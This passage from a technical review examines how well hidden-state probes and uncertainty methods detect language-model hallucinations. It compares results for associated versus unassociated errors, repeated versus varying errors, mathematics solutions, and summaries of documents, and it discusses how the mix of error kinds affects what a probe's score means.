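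False relations are also more common than the long spans suggest. A wrong birth year, for example, is a false relation between a real person and a real year, even though an annotator can mark it as a short span. Whether a probe catches an error probably depends less on the error's form than on whether the model had a strong association to draw on.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted a model's wrong answers into two kinds. They used 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama-3-8B complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was smaller. Their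 example of an associated error is "Chicago", because Obama's name and Chicago often occur together in training text. An example of an unassociated error is answering "Portland" for a person the model has learned almost nothing about.

On Llama-3-8B, existing detection methods had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, whether or not the result is true.

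Some of this gap is inevitable because of how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed errors as "associated" when those errors depended on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do, so the hidden states were likely to look alike. The researchers acknowledge this for attention, and they got the same result when they corrupted the hidden states directly as a separate check. But the experiment used one-line prompts, and "associated" is not quite the same as "false relation".

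A pooled AUC can conceal such a weakness. Because AUC is an average over pairs of one false and one true item,

pooled AUC = Σ (share of false items of kind k) · (AUC for kind k),

provided that each kind is compared with the same true items. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. If a detector had an AUC of 0.59 on these and 0.90 on the rest, its pooled AUC would be 0.85, which looks good. But if the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers would catch about 70% of the unassociated errors and 17% of the associated ones.

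Associated errors, which detectors mostly miss, also make up a larger share of errors on famous subjects. They were about 1% of all errors on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and about three in ten on those with the most, where 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A biography of a famous person may contain fewer errors, but a probe will probably catch a smaller share of them.

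### Guesses and repeated mistakes

Another way to sort errors is to ask the model the same question many times. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of the model's most likely answer. The table gives the range of the probes' AUCs across four models.

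| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUC for recognising the pattern |
|---|---|
| The model refuses to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| At least half are correct | 0.81–0.88 |
| At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| One correct and one wrong answer are about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| There are more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

These AUCs measure how well a probe distinguishes one pattern from the others, so they don't measure how many false answers it would catch. Still, a probe can easily detect that a model has no settled answer, but is much worse at detecting a settled answer that is wrong.

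Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured error detection in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn" and those that vary "transient". The table gives AUCs on TriviaQA for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
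|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Probe trained on another quiz set (SciQ) | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy can hardly do better than guessing on repeated errors, since the sampled answers all agree. The probes do better, but their AUCs of 0.79 and 0.93 correspond to recalls of about 45% and 78% at a 10% false positive rate, again assuming bell-shaped scores. Tan and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each kind of error. A probe trained on the usual mixture, with fewer repeated errors to learn from, might do worse on them. We can't tell from the quiz set that Obeso and colleagues filtered for consistency, because five wrong answers out of five can be one mistake repeated or five different guesses.

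The results of Cheang and colleagues suggest why repeated errors are harder for probes to catch. When a model guesses, it has little stored information about the subject, and its hidden states reflect that. But it probably retrieves a misconception in much the same way as a correct answer, so a probe that has mainly learned to detect missing information would miss the error.

The model's internal states can still hold some information about the correct answer, however. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. For questions that Mistral-7B mostly got wrong but answered correctly at least once, choosing the answer with the best probe score raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. This works only if the right answer appears among the samples. An error can also recur because of how the question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*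 (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from those that recur under any phrasing. Repeated sampling from one prompt cannot distinguish the two.

Repeated errors will probably matter more for stronger models. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Different models rarely repeat the same error, though. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one. Probing a second model's hidden states as it reads the answer therefore helps. On the repeated errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.874 for a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states.

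Training may also turn guesses into repeated errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied six models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded a response if its final answer was correct. The reasoning before the answer often included false statements, and the reward reinforced those too. Atmakuru and Goyal turned the false statements into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the models chose them. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set. The models also chose "None of the above" about 7 percentage points less often.

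The study is only indirect evidence about detection, because it didn't test probes and choosing a false option differs from writing it unprompted. But the effect was strongest for the hardest training questions. If it carries over to free writing, some errors about obscure subjects, which probes now catch relatively well, could start to look like recalled facts.

### Does the mathematics result show a general signal of correctness?

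Obeso and colleagues also applied their probes to 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They scored each solution by the highest probe score among its tokens, and a language model judged whether the final answer was right. The probes separated right from wrong solutions well, even though they had not been trained on mathematics. The team infers that the probes detect signals of correctness beyond invented entities, but says the extent of this needs further study.

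| Method | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUC, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the least likely token | 0.714 | 0.780 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.782 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy of ten sampled answers | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.864 |

Uncertainty is a simpler explanation. A solution is more likely to be wrong if many continuations seemed plausible to the model at some step, and a probe trained on guessed names and dates has learned to respond to something similar. On the 8B model, semantic entropy, which needs no training, does slightly better than the linear probe. The probe's lead of 0.07 on the 70B model is harder to explain by uncertainty, but the token-level baselines may be weak. On another set of mathematics problems, Orgad and colleagues got an AUC of 0.75 from the lowest token score over a whole response by Llama-3-8B, and 0.89 when they used only the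 tokens of the final answer. They also found that a probe moved to a new task rarely did better than such token scores, though transfer from TriviaQA to mathematics followed a pattern they could not explain.

Problem difficulty could also explain part of the result. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, and longer solutions, like longer entity spans, tend to score higher when the score is the maximum over all tokens. With independent false alarms on 0.1% of tokens, a correct solution of 200 tokens crosses the threshold 18% of the time and one of 600 tokens 45% of the time. A probe could then rank solutions partly by length, without responding to any specific mistake. Comparing solutions of similar length, on problems of similar difficulty, would test this. Adding the probe to a classifier that already uses token probabilities and repeated answers, as Li and colleagues did for cybersecurity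 questions, would test the first explanation.

So the MATH result is good evidence that these probes can pick out doubtful solutions, but only weak evidence that they detect faulty reasoning. A model that computes Lovelace's age as 37 may not be uncertain at any token, because the subtraction is easy and the error comes from ignoring her birthday. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also found that methods based on hidden states or uncertainty did well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but it separates errors caused by unstable inference from those caused by confidently held wrong knowledge. It considers comparison with outside evidence the most direct check for confident errors.

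### Contradictions of a supplied document

When a model summarises a document, a statement can be unfaithful to the document and still be true. If the document wrongly says that Lovelace was born in 1816, a summary that gives the correct year, 1815, contradicts it, while a summary that gives 1816 is faithful but false. A probe trained on quiz answers should give 1816 the higher hallucination score, but someone checking summaries against the document would want 1815 to score higher.

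Researchers have therefore trained probes specifically for this task. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained span-level probes that score text as the model writes it, on tasks such as document summarisation. Later probes, including those trained on RAGTruth and those in ProbeDrift, have still had difficulty with summaries.

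Probes may be particularly likely to miss facts that the model adds from memory. If a summary of an article about Lovelace mentions her father but the article doesn't, the model has recalled a true fact, and its hidden states would look like those for any other recalled fact. A direct contradiction of the article might be easier to detect, because the model has conflicting information in its context. Existing benchmarks often can't be used to test this difference. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, points out that some of their labels don't distinguish between contradictions, unsupported additions, substituted entities and invalid inferences.

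### The mix of errors and the meaning of a score

A change in the mix of claims can alter what a probe's scores mean, even if the probe behaves the same way on each kind of claim. The numbers in this example are invented, because no published study appears to report calibration by kind of error for a probe on long texts. Suppose a probe responds mainly to unfamiliar subjects. Many true citations are obscure, so they also get fairly high scores, and only 45% of the citations that score 0.6 are false. True claims about relations between famous people rarely score that high, so 75% of the relational claims that score 0.6 are false. If the developer calibrated the probe on equal numbers of citations and relational claims with that score, 0.6 is right on average, but too high for the citations and too low for the relational claims.

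| Claims that score 0.6 | Share that is false |
|---|---|
| Half citations, half relations (the calibration set) | 60% |
| 90% citations, as in a literature review | 48% |
| 90% relations, as in a historical essay | 72% |

The scores could also be too low. If a model invents most of its references, citations that score 0.6 may be false far more than 60% of the time. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) sorted a detector's misses in financial question answering into nine categories, but miss rates at one cut-off don't show whether the scores match the share of claims that are false.

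Separate corrections for citations and dates don't help with misconceptions, because developers can't pick those out without knowing which claims are false. Developers could sample several continuations at each claim, then fit one correction for claims that the model repeats every time and another for claims that vary. But sampling would make detection much slower, and a repeated misconception would still get the same correction as the far more numerous facts that the model repeats correctly.
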